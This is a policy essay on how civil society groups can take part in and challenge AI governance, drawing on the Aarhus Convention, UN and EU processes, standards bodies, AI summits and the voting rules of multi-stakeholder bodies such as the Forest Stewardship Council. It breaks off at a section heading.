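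- **Participation.** Before an authority approves a project such as a large power station, it must consult the public while all options are still open, and take the comments into account.
- **Justice.** People can go to court if an authority refuses them information or ignores their right to take part, and in many cases if an authority or a company breaks environmental law. The procedure must not be "prohibitively expensive".

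An environmental group that meets the requirements of national law automatically has enough of an interest to challenge such an approval. But when the group BUND challenged a coal power station at Lünen, German law let it rely only on rules that protected individuals, which excluded most nature protection. The EU's highest court rejected that limit in 2011. BUND then got the initial permit annulled, but the owner obtained a new one and the power station opened in 2013.

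Environmental groups can also ask EU institutions to review their own decisions. A group qualifies if it is independent and non-profit and has worked to protect the environment for more than two years. If the Commission rejects the request, the group can go to the EU's courts. A similar rule for AI would let an established rights group challenge the AI Office's decision not to investigate a developer.

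If a government breaks the convention, anyone can complain to its compliance committee. Its nine members serve in a personal capacity, and both environmental groups and governments can nominate candidates. The committee first considers whether the complainant could have used the national courts. The government then has up to five months to reply, both sides can speak at a hearing, and the committee publishes its findings. A meeting of all the parties decides whether to endorse the findings, and it can caution a country or suspend its privileges. Neither the committee nor the meeting can cancel a permit or award compensation.

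The committee has got some laws changed, but slowly. In 2010, it found that going to court over the environment in Britain cost too much. Three years later, England and Wales capped what a losing claimant pays the other side, normally at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. In 2017 the government let judges raise the caps, and in 2021 Britain was still in breach. The campaign group ClientEarth complained in 2008 that the EU's review procedure was too narrow. The EU at first resisted the committee's findings, and widened the procedure only in 2021.

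A government that doesn't care about its reputation can leave the convention. In 2021, Belarus dissolved Ecohome, an environmental group that had used the convention against the government. The other parties suspended Belarus's privileges, and it withdrew the following year.

The convention already covers some effects of AI, such as the water and electricity that data centres use. It has one large gap as a model for AI safety, because its right to information applies to public authorities, while developers hold most safety records. A later protocol partly solved the same problem for pollution by requiring factories to report their emissions to a public register. An AI law could do the same for serious incidents.

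### Would wider standing bring bad lawsuits?

Developers have good reason to worry that wider standing would bring obstruction and weak claims. Until 2004, anyone could sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public without having lost anything. One Beverly Hills law firm used a front group to sue about 2,000 car repair shops, mostly over minor violations, then offered to settle for cash. Voters responded by requiring plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

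Serious claims can cause delay too. In January 2025, the British government said that opponents had taken 58% of decisions on major infrastructure to court, and that these challenges took about a year and a half on average to resolve. Several generations of AI models could come out in that time.

German environmental groups have a much better record. According to the Berlin research institute UfU, they won at least partly in about half of their lawsuits between 2013 and 2016, far more often than people who sue German authorities in general. This is partly because groups with little money choose their cases carefully. But their success rate also means that authorities had broken the law in many of these cases, and those decisions would probably have survived if the groups had not had standing to sue. A requirement of two years' genuine work would also have excluded the Beverly Hills front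 group.

The worry about delay applies mainly to lawsuits that stop a project, because a right to a reply doesn't stop anything. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) mentions Britain's "super-complaints", which let approved groups raise problems that affect many consumers. The regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days. In 2005, Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, which banks had sold to many people who could never have claimed on it. This first got a regulator to examine the problem, and after years of further investigations and litigation, the banks paid back more than £38 billion.

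The AI Office could handle super-complaints about general-purpose models with few extra staff. If approved groups sent it 40 a year and each took one person two weeks, that would be 80 weeks of work, or about two full-time posts. The model would stay on sale while the office considered a complaint, unless the Commission used its own power to order urgent measures. A group that thought the AI Office had ignored its evidence could ask a court to make the office reconsider, as Schrems did in Ireland.

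## Where do civil society groups have a seat, and what can they do there?

A civil society group with a seat on the body that writes the rules might influence a decision before it is made, whereas a complaint or lawsuit challenges it afterward. How useful the seat is depends on who chooses the participants, what they can see, whether they can set the agenda or vote, and whether anyone has to respond to them.

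In a survey for CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, only 17% of civil society organisations said they try to influence how AI is developed, used or regulated. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such work.

### Two days in Geneva

Governments, companies and civil society take part together in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 3,000 people came to the Dialogue's first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including delegations from 163 countries and people from more than 1,000 other organisations. Other attendance figures range from 2,200 to 4,200.

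Groups needed accreditation, and nobody could attend purely as a private individual, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Each of the four thematic discussions had one chair from a government and one from outside government, and the organisers invited applications for these posts, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. On the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital rights groups, gave a keynote speech, which APC (2026) published.

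Diplomats kept control of the overall agenda and the official record. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Dialogue and requires the assembly's president to appoint two co-chairs for each meeting. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The only requirement for who they are is that one comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. However, both co-chairs in 2026 were ambassadors, from Estonia and El Salvador, and both co-chairs for 2027 are also ambassadors.

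The organisers received 1,532 written submissions before the meeting and published them. Giving each of the 1,000 outside organisations three minutes to speak at the meeting would have taken 50 hours, so there wasn't time for all of them, and groups complained about how speakers were chosen. Three weeks after the meeting, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the UN to tell speakers clearly when they are on the list, make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead, explain what the co-chairs of each discussion are supposed to do, and provide a way to contribute for people who attend but don't get to speak.

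The coalitions welcomed the Dialogue and praised its co-chairs, but thought that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part in it and that groups had few chances to engage directly with governments. Zach Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law was more positive in the center's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), praising the UN for putting governments, companies and civil society in the same room instead of holding separate meetings. Both accounts can be right, because campaigners can spend two days in a room with ministers without getting a reply from any of them.

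### A summary that nobody negotiated

The Dialogue ended without a negotiated text, as the UN had intended. The UN reasons that countries can take part on a more equal footing if they don't have to bargain over wording. According to ICAAD, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia gave a different reason at the close. He said the world already has enough principles for AI but lacks practical ways to carry them out.

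Both reasons are sensible, but they left the co-chairs' summary as the main thing civil society could influence. The five coalitions asked the co-chairs to make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and using AI. They also wanted the summary to name uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The UN lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the summary, which include human rights and the protection of children but not precaution or bans.

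The co-chairs may have had good reasons, since they were describing what participants agreed on, and many governments would oppose a list of bans. But they had no duty to tell the coalitions why they had accepted some requests and not others. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss what should happen next, including 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that people in all the small groups on human rights in AI governance complained that it was unclear how outsiders' contributions affected the results.

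This will matter more at the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The resolution requires the next co-chairs to hold "intergovernmental consultations" to agree on common understandings about priorities for governing AI. These understandings will feed into a UN review of digital cooperation, expected in September 2027 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The co-chairs have to take other contributions into account, but the consultations are between governments. Civil society could therefore have a larger role in the open discussion than in reaching the agreement.

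Human rights groups have a particular reason to worry about that. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, compared the statements governments made in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, nor did Japan or Türkiye. If every government has to accept the common understandings, negotiators may keep the wording on rights vague to get agreement, with no campaigner present to object.

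The New York co-chairs could reduce this risk without changing the resolution. They could publish a draft before governments settle on it, invite comments, and explain in a few pages how they dealt with the main ones.

### Many forums instead of one

Some civil society groups do not want the UN to handle all AI governance. In October 2026, 80 organisations and experts endorsed an open letter from MAP-AI, a project on participation in AI governance. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, runs the project with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The signatories want governments to base AI rules on international human rights law. They oppose using the urgency of the risks as an excuse to leave people out, and they want outsiders involved to guard against both regulatory capture and abuse by governments.

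The signatories prefer several overlapping initiatives to a single treaty and a global regulator. One advantage is that a company or government that dominates one forum does not automatically control the others. But this approach also puts small groups at a disadvantage. A company with 50 policy staff can attend every meeting, while a group with two has to choose, and it may choose badly because it often cannot tell in advance which forum will matter. Visas and fares make the choice harder for groups in poorer countries.

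### Forty experts who represent only themselves

The UN resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the panel that advises the EU's AI Office. The UN panel's 40 members write a yearly report summarizing research on AI's benefits and risks, and present it at the Dialogue. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and the panel has no seats reserved for civil society.

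Anyone could apply to join the UN's AI panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He then proposed a list of 40, with no more than two people of the same nationality or employer. The General Assembly appointed all of them by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States voted against because it considers the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because one member was a manager at a Russian state-owned bank.

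Most members of the UN panel are academics. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists one person each from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce. It also lists Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online, and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner and one of the panel's two co-chairs. So people who share the concerns of rights groups have influence on the panel, but they answer to no group, and the groups could not have picked them.

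Candidates for the panel had to disclose their conflicts of interest to the UN, but the resolution does not say that anyone must publish them. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found no individual declarations in the panel's first report, published in July. The report listed the panel's donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amount or conditions of each donation. Tucker and colleagues say these omissions are not evidence of capture. They want the panel to publish its members' interests, as the EU's medicines agency does for its experts, and to set up a committee that decides when a member should step aside.

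The case for publishing is strong. UN staff do not review or approve the panel's findings, which protects the panel from political pressure but makes outsiders the main check on it. Outsiders could check its work better if they knew which members held shares in the companies under discussion.

Tucker and colleagues also could not tell why the report gave so much more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of systems already in use. There may be a good scientific reason. But the panel sets its own priorities and may consult outsiders only informally, so a group that studies biased welfare systems has no formal way to ask for a chapter on those systems.

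### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have also held a series of AI summits, each with a different host. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, was small and focused on the dangers of frontier AI. The British government invited a few civil society organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Just before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, called it a missed opportunity because the people AI affects most had so little part in it.

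*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how civil society's access to AI summits changed. For the 2025 Paris summit, the French organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders. The groups' influence varied, and access to the main summit was restricted. India went further for the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Before the summit, its government set up working groups and accredited events run by outside organisations. The main programme included civil society sessions, and the public could attend.

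The summit's organisers did not let civil society in on the day the Indian prime minister spoke, when heads of state and company executives were present. More than 90 countries signed the summit's declaration, but Hickok and colleagues found little connection between it and the discussions that academics and civil society had held. They also thought it fell short on human rights and had no way to check whether anyone kept the voluntary commitments. They conclude that civil society groups increasingly speak at summits but are still largely excluded from setting the agenda and deciding the outcome.

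Hickok and colleagues work for the two organisations behind MAP-AI, which held its own event with over 400 people in Delhi, so they have an interest in a larger role for civil society groups. They are more generous to India than they needed to be, though, which makes their account more credible. A working group that meets for months before a summit can do useful work even if none of it is reflected in the final declaration. But the next host can abandon the working groups, because the summits have no permanent secretariat or rules of procedure.

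### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the dates at the UN Dialogue. Speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 governments, he called for processes truly open to all stakeholders and said the UN should set an example in its own practices. Swiss diplomats told the meeting on 8 July that participation must be built in from the start, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

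The preparations partly live up to this. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines the results of a roundtable in Zurich on 1 April with suggestions from the wider community. Civil society groups attended the roundtable, along with officials, companies and academics, more than a year before the summit, which is early enough to influence the agenda. But the roundtable was by invitation only, so the hosts chose which groups had this chance.

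In August, the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" for the 2027 Geneva AI summit and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Civil society groups are on the list of participants, as they were in Delhi. Geneva would be a clear improvement on Delhi if these groups could comment on a draft of the declaration and attend on the day the leaders speak.

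### Who wrote Europe's Code of Practice?

The summits produce declarations that commit their signatories to little. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models matters more in practice, because the AI Office uses it to judge whether the developers that signed it comply with the AI Act.

Thirteen independent experts, mostly academics, led the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office chose them and let other organisations and individuals apply to take part. Nearly 1,000 did. Participants belonged to one or more of four working groups, received every draft and could comment on it in writing. Deadlines were short. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, which is manageable for a company's legal department but difficult for a charity whose only AI specialist has other work.

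The AI Office also invited developers to separate workshops with the experts in each round of drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying, criticised this as privileged access. It reported that other participants were mostly limited to large online meetings, where they typed questions into an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. It thought developers had used their advantage to weaken the Code.

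The Commission's explanation was that developers would be the ones following the Code, and it said it would share the workshop minutes with all participants. The AI Act also supports unequal roles, because Article 56 lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society and others "may support the process". Some of the discussion also had to be with developers, because if only the company can run a model, the experts have to ask it whether a test is feasible.

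This justifies holding technical meetings with developers, but it doesn't justify the lack of similar meetings for other people. Rights groups also know things the experts needed to learn, such as how discrimination comes to light. The minutes were a useful safeguard, but a group reading them could not interrupt when a developer exaggerated the cost of a test.

In the second draft, developers of the most capable models would always have had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The experts moved this risk to an optional list in the third draft, a change that matters a great deal to human rights groups. In the final Code, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Risks to fundamental rights are on a broader list that developers use to identify other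 risks they should assess.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. The AI Act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, but a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one. It's also hard to prove that the separate workshops caused the change. Companies didn't get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the final Code.

That refusal points to an advantage developers would have had however the meetings were run. The Code is voluntary, and everyone involved knew it would fail if most developers stayed away. It loses one of the companies it is for if Google walks out, but only some credibility if a rights group does.

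Developers that signed the Code also have a continuing role as members of a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply it. Civil society groups are not members, though the taskforce can consult them.

### The AI Act's advisory forum

The AI Act gives civil society a permanent seat on an advisory forum. Article 67 requires the forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and large and small companies. The Commission appoints the members for two years and can extend their terms to four. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, ENISA and the three European standards organisations are permanent members. The forum elects its two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year and can set up subgroups.

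The forum advises the Commission and the board of national regulators. The Commission must consult it before asking for new standards on AI, or before writing its own technical rules when no suitable standards exist. A rights group in the forum would hear about these decisions before most outsiders.

The Act says the forum can write opinions when the board or the Commission requests them. It doesn't clearly let the forum start its own inquiry, for example into why the AI Office hasn't acted on an incident. Members have no right to see developers' files, and neither the Commission nor the board has to explain why it rejected their advice. The forum publishes an annual report, which is probably the best place for members to raise subjects that the board and the Commission haven't asked about.

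Because the Commission picks the members, it could leave out its most persistent critics and still meet the requirement for balance. Publishing its reasons for each appointment would make that harder.

### The standards committee

Many of the details of the AI Act will be in technical standards. The Act requires high-risk products, such as hiring tools, to have suitable data and human oversight, but it doesn't specify exactly what that means. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirement the standard covers. Whoever writes the standard on bias therefore has a large say in how much testing a hiring tool needs.

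Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, began work in 2021. In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 of the committee's members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and only 9% from civil society. That 9% is about 13 people, spread over five working groups.

The committee is technically open to everyone. A group can join through its country's standards body. Some of these bodies charge a fee, but the staff time required is a larger burden. Four European organisations receive EU funding to represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standards work.

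Civil society groups can comment on drafts, and the four funded organisations can submit formal opinions, but none of them can vote. National standards bodies vote, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. A consumer group that wants to stop a standard therefore has to persuade national delegations, many of which include people from the companies the standard covers.

CEN and CENELEC have a good case that counting members exaggerates industry's power. Their committees are supposed to work by consensus, which means trying to resolve any serious and lasting objection from an important interest. A consumer expert who has read the draft closely can therefore achieve more than her single seat suggests. Companies also want different things, since a start-up may prefer a cheap test and a testing firm an expensive one. JTC 21 has a task group to help a wider range of people take part, and every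 draft goes to public consultation in the member countries.

The Commission has its own safeguards. It asked CEN and CENELEC to involve civil society and to find experts on fundamental rights, and it checks each finished standard before giving it legal effect. But it cannot easily rewrite a standard, and if it rejects one, companies have to wait longer for guidance.

The standards were due in 2025, and most were late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that small groups of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and that a standard could skip its final vote if countries had approved it at the consultation stage. The drafts would still go back to the working groups. The hurry was understandable, because the Commission and companies that needed the standards were pressing for them. But who writes a draft matters more when fewer people do it, and a civil society group whose only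 expert has one day a week for this work is unlikely to be included.

In standards work, unlike most of the other processes, each comment goes into a table beside the clause it concerns, and the committee records what it decided to do about it. A consumer group whose comment is rejected still knows that someone considered it. The UN and the AI summits could copy this with little effort.

### The convention drafted without critics in the room

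The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation that includes the European Court of Human Rights, has written the first binding international treaty on AI and human rights. Civil society groups had observer status on the committee responsible, so they could attend its full meetings and comment. In January 2023, the committee moved the drafting to a smaller group open only to states that might sign the treaty. Euractiv reported that the United States, which is not a member but took part as an observer country, had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating position to outsiders.

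Governments often negotiate treaties in private because diplomats can offer a compromise more easily if it won't be reported the next day. The full committee still had to approve the text, and the Council of Europe published several drafts. But observers could not see which country had asked for which change, or argue against a change while the wording was still open.

The draft published in February 2023 applied to AI systems whether a public body or a private company developed or used them. The final treaty, which governments adopted in May 2024, applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the treaty's aims. Countries also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must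 still respect international law.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI system that rejects tenants from certain neighbourhoods. Under the first wording, the treaty's rules would have covered the landlord as much as a public housing office. Under the final wording, a country could deal with the landlord through another measure of its choosing, which might be much weaker.

Campaign groups publicly opposed both changes in the last months of the talks. Governments that refused to bind their companies would probably have refused even with campaigners in the room, so the groups' exclusion doesn't fully explain the changes. The looser wording also allows countries with different legal systems to join. But open drafting would have forced those governments to defend the changes in front of people who understood them, and voters at home could then have asked about them.

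The treaty calls for countries to discuss important questions about AI through public debate and "multistakeholder consultation", as appropriate. Its drafters evidently did not consider this appropriate for their own work on the treaty.

### A British committee waits for an answer

National parliaments give civil society groups a more modest role. When Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, studied AI regulation, it let outside groups send written evidence and invited some people to answer questions in public. Witnesses do not choose the subject or vote on the report, but they can read each other's evidence, including evidence from companies and ministers.

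The committee published its report in autumn 2026. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) summarises the three principles the committee considered fundamental: equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy. The committee found that AI systems can entrench and worsen discrimination.

British governments are expected to respond to such reports within two months, so the committee's evidence should eventually get a written answer. The response was due by 14 November. Representatives of ten organisations, including Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, wrote to the prime minister on 1 December to complain that the government had still not responded. They called for a law with binding duties for those who develop and use AI, an independent regulator, and bans on uses incompatible with human rights. They also want Britain to ratify the Council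 of Europe's treaty.

The deadline gave the groups something specific to complain about when the response came two and a half weeks late. The delay was not a scandal, as governments often miss this deadline, and a prompt response could still have rejected every recommendation. No one could make the same complaint after the Dialogue in Geneva, because the UN's co-chairs were not required to reply.

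### How the seats compare

The table covers the same questions for each body. The answers are about civil society groups, except in the row on the UN's scientific panel, whose members represent only themselves.

| Body | Who chose the participants? | What could they see? | Could they set the agenda or vote? | Did anyone have to answer them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | The UN, through accreditation | Open sessions and published submissions | Some co-chaired discussions, but diplomats set the main topics and nobody voted | No |
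| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposed 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them | The panel's own drafts | Yes, members decide what the report covers | No |
| AI summit in Delhi | The Indian government, though the public could attend | Most sessions, but not the day of the prime minister's speech | They ran their own events, but had little influence on the declaration | No |
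| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, from those who applied | Every draft, and minutes of the developers' workshops | No, 13 experts decided the text | No, not individually |
| AI Act advisory forum | The Commission | What the Commission shares, but not developers' files | They elect the co-chairs and give advice on request | No |
| European AI standards committee | National standards bodies, or the four EU-funded organisations | Working drafts | They can propose changes, but only national bodies vote | Yes, the committee records what it does with comments |
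| Council of Europe treaty | The treaty committee, as observers | Full meetings and published drafts, but not the drafting group | No | No |
| UK human rights committee | Anyone could write, and the committee chose the witnesses | Published evidence | No | The government owes the committee a response |

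## Which rules keep one group from dominating a multi-stakeholder body?

Few AI bodies with seats for civil society give it a vote. In other industries, campaign groups have had votes for decades on bodies that certify timber, inspect clothing factories or check how technology companies respond to censorship. These multi-stakeholder bodies include companies, civil society and sometimes governments. In many of them, civil society has at least as many seats as industry but still often fails to get the decisions it wants.

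### Forty initiatives and a harsh verdict

MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, spent ten years studying international initiatives that set voluntary standards for companies or governments. Its report *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) covers 40 of them, including Fairtrade International and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which works on free expression and privacy. The researchers interviewed hundreds of people, analysed more than 1,500 pages of policies and procedures, and observed some initiatives' meetings.

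*Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a report on 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, concluded that the "grand experiment" had failed to protect human rights, although the initiatives were useful for learning and building trust. Only 13% had people from the groups they were meant to protect, such as farm workers, on their governing bodies. Of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, one required companies to pay a living wage by a fixed date. Almost a third of the 40 had no complaints procedure, and only 7 of the 27 that had one disclosed specific outcomes. In the previous five years, only 5 of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effect on the people they were supposed to protect.

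An earlier count of seats makes this verdict more surprising. *The New Regulators?* (2017), by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, compared the governing bodies of 43 initiatives, using what the initiatives published about themselves. Civil society was the largest group on 18 and industry on only 16. But on three bodies, including the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, industry had at least four times as many representatives as any other group, and none of the three had voting rules to offset this.

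According to MSI Integrity, campaign groups need companies' support for any major reform because decisions require a majority or a consensus. Companies that oppose a reform can also drag out the discussion until a small group runs out of money and staff time.

Defenders of the initiatives replied that MSI Integrity had judged them by a promise they never made. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* objects to the "faulty premise" that such bodies are a permanent substitute for government regulation. Bennett Freeman, a co-founder of GNI, wrote in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Rethinking MSIs* that they were meant to supplement governments that could not or would not act. ISEAL, an association of sustainability standards, points in its *Response to MSI Integrity report* to more than 700 studies of such schemes' effects and calls for more attention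 to the differences between schemes.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because MSI Integrity was warning governments not to treat the initiatives as a substitute for regulation, and the Fair Labor Association agrees that more regulation is necessary. ISEAL is right that a single verdict cannot fit 40 such different bodies. But the benefits it lists are mostly to small farmers' profits, wildlife and tree cover, and it accepts that standards alone can do only so much for human rights. Neither side knows what would have happened without the initiatives, so MSI Integrity's study is better evidence about how they work than about whether they left people better or worse off.

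### Getting your way without a majority

In *Rethinking MSIs*, Tweedie and Giannini compare companies in multi-stakeholder initiatives to foxes guarding a chicken coop that they helped to design and build. A group that helps to write a body's rules has many ways to control it later, and governments can use most of them too.

| Route to control | What a developer might do | What a government might do |
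|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | Recommend groups that it funds | Veto its critics, or send groups that it runs |
| Agenda | Allow debate on how to test a chatbot, but not on whether to release it | Rule out police and military uses |
| Drafting | Lend an engineer to write the first draft | Move the drafting to a closed group of states |
| Chair and secretariat | Chair the board, or second staff to it | Insist on a diplomat as chair |
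| Funding | Threaten to stop paying its dues | Pay travel costs only for friendly groups |
| Information | Call its test results trade secrets | Classify the evidence |
| Decisions before the meeting | Agree a joint position with other developers | Settle the text in private talks with other states |

Control of the agenda is especially common in AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, cite interviews in which people who work on AI said that companies tended to ask the public for quick reactions to narrow questions and seldom let outsiders help decide which problem to work on.

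The chair matters because she decides when to end a discussion and whether the members have reached a consensus. Meta chairs the operating board of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a technology industry body with 44 member companies, according to GIFCT (2026). By contrast, the Global Network Initiative's *Governance Charter* requires an independent chair approved by a majority of each group of members. The vice-chair can't come from a company.

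A host can also close a body it dislikes. Cohen and Suzor mention that Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees objected to some of its members, and that Twitter dissolved its Trust and Safety Council after the company changed owners. A body established by law is safer because the host would have to persuade legislators to abolish it.

### When a government dominates

Governments often control who can attend a meeting. At the United Nations, a committee of 19 states recommends which organisations should receive consultative status, which lets them attend many UN meetings and speak at some. A committee member can delay an application for years by repeatedly asking questions. The International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waited about 15 years and received around 100 questions, all from India. In December 2022, the committee's parent body,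 the Economic and Social Council, overruled the committee.

In UN talks on cybersecurity, a single government could keep an organisation out by objecting to it. In 2022, Russia blocked 27 organisations and Ukraine blocked five. The same rule in an AI forum would let any government exclude groups that had investigated its use of facial recognition.

Governments can also fill civil society's seats with their own people. In 2025, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 organisations from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan that had consultative status, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or Communist Party. A count of seats would still include these groups as civil society.

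Reprisals can do more harm than a veto, because they also frighten people who could have had a seat. In September 2013, Chinese officials stopped the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she was leaving for human rights training in Geneva. She became seriously ill in detention and died in March 2014.

Freeman acknowledges that governments have harassed activists who took part in the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which publishes what companies pay governments for oil, gas and minerals. The initiative does punish this, but when it suspended Azerbaijan in March 2017 for restricting civil society, Azerbaijan promptly left. Suspension works only on a government that wants to stay, as the Aarhus Convention's members also found with Belarus.

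A government can even limit what happens in a body it doesn't belong to. GNI has no government members. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left it in 2013, after revelations about surveillance by the National Security Agency. EFF said it could no longer put its name to joint statements because GNI's companies had been blocked from sharing crucial information about what the US government was doing. A different voting rule would not have freed the companies to share that information.

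### Sixty, twenty-five and fifteen

Voting rules make a large difference in bodies where members can speak freely. Suppose an AI body has 100 members, with 60 from industry, 25 from governments and 15 from civil society, and each group votes as a bloc.

If each member has one vote, industry decides everything alone. Raising the threshold to two thirds would help civil society very little, because industry could get all seven of the extra votes it would need from governments.

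Another option is to put each group in its own chamber and give every chamber a third of the total vote. One civil society member's vote would then count as much as four industry votes. With a simple majority, any two chambers could outvote the third, so civil society could now defeat industry if governments sided with it, but industry and governments together could still outvote civil society.

If all three chambers must agree, civil society can block any proposal, and so can industry. The table shows how much this protection reduces the number of proposals that pass, assuming that each chamber supports 70 of every 100 proposals, independently of the others.

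| Rule | Proposals that pass | Proposals that pass against civil society's wishes | Proposals civil society wants that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote | 70 | 21 | 21 |
| Two of the three chambers | 78 | 15 | 6 |
| All three chambers | 34 | 0 | 36 |

When all three chambers must agree, no proposal can pass without civil society's consent, but about half of the 70 proposals it supports fail. The actual loss would probably be greater, because industry is most likely to oppose the proposals civil society cares about most.

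Who gains from deadlock depends on which rules apply until the body agrees. If developers may release models freely in the meantime, a developer that wants no safety standard can keep voting no. If a strict temporary standard applies instead, the same developer has a reason to negotiate.

Chambers also give companies and governments more reason to take over civil society's seats. If all chambers must agree, a company or government that gets eight friendly groups admitted to the 15-member civil society chamber can decide its vote and so remove civil society's veto. Industry would not need those eight groups under one member, one vote.

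Even a clear majority can lose to outside pressure. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff threatened to resign and investors demanded his return. He was back within days, and most of the board members who had dismissed him left. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board had not given clear and persuasive reasons, so its decision looked arbitrary to outsiders.

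### Three chambers for the forests

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, has for decades divided its members into environmental, social and economic chambers. According to FSC, each chamber has a third of the vote, split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the vote and individuals 10%, as FSC US explains. This weighting makes it hard to take over a chamber by signing up hundreds of individuals. The board has 12 members, four from each chamber, according to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*.

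A motion at the general assembly needs the support of all three chambers. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali*, a campaign group's account of the 2022 assembly, reports complaints that the timber industry organises to veto the most important reforms, which is the deadlock the voting example predicts.

Earthsight also criticises a change that did pass in Bali, which it treats as a cynical example of industry's influence. FSC had long refused to certify plantations on land that companies had cleared of natural forest after 1994. Members moved the cut-off date to the end of 2020, on condition that companies make up for earlier damage. But if every chamber had to agree, industry could not have imposed this change without the votes of the environmental and social chambers, though they may have been wrong to accept it.

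A more serious weakness is that companies can leave and set up their own body, which makes a veto less effective. In 1999, European forest owners founded a rival to FSC, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. It certifies more forest than FSC does, and it was one of the three bodies in the 2017 count where industry had at least four times as many representatives as anyone else. AI developers could do the same unless the law required them to follow the original body's standards.

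It is also unclear how much FSC's balanced voting has helped forests or the people who live in them. MSI Integrity describes outside research on farming and forestry initiatives as mixed and inconclusive.

### A century of three-way votes

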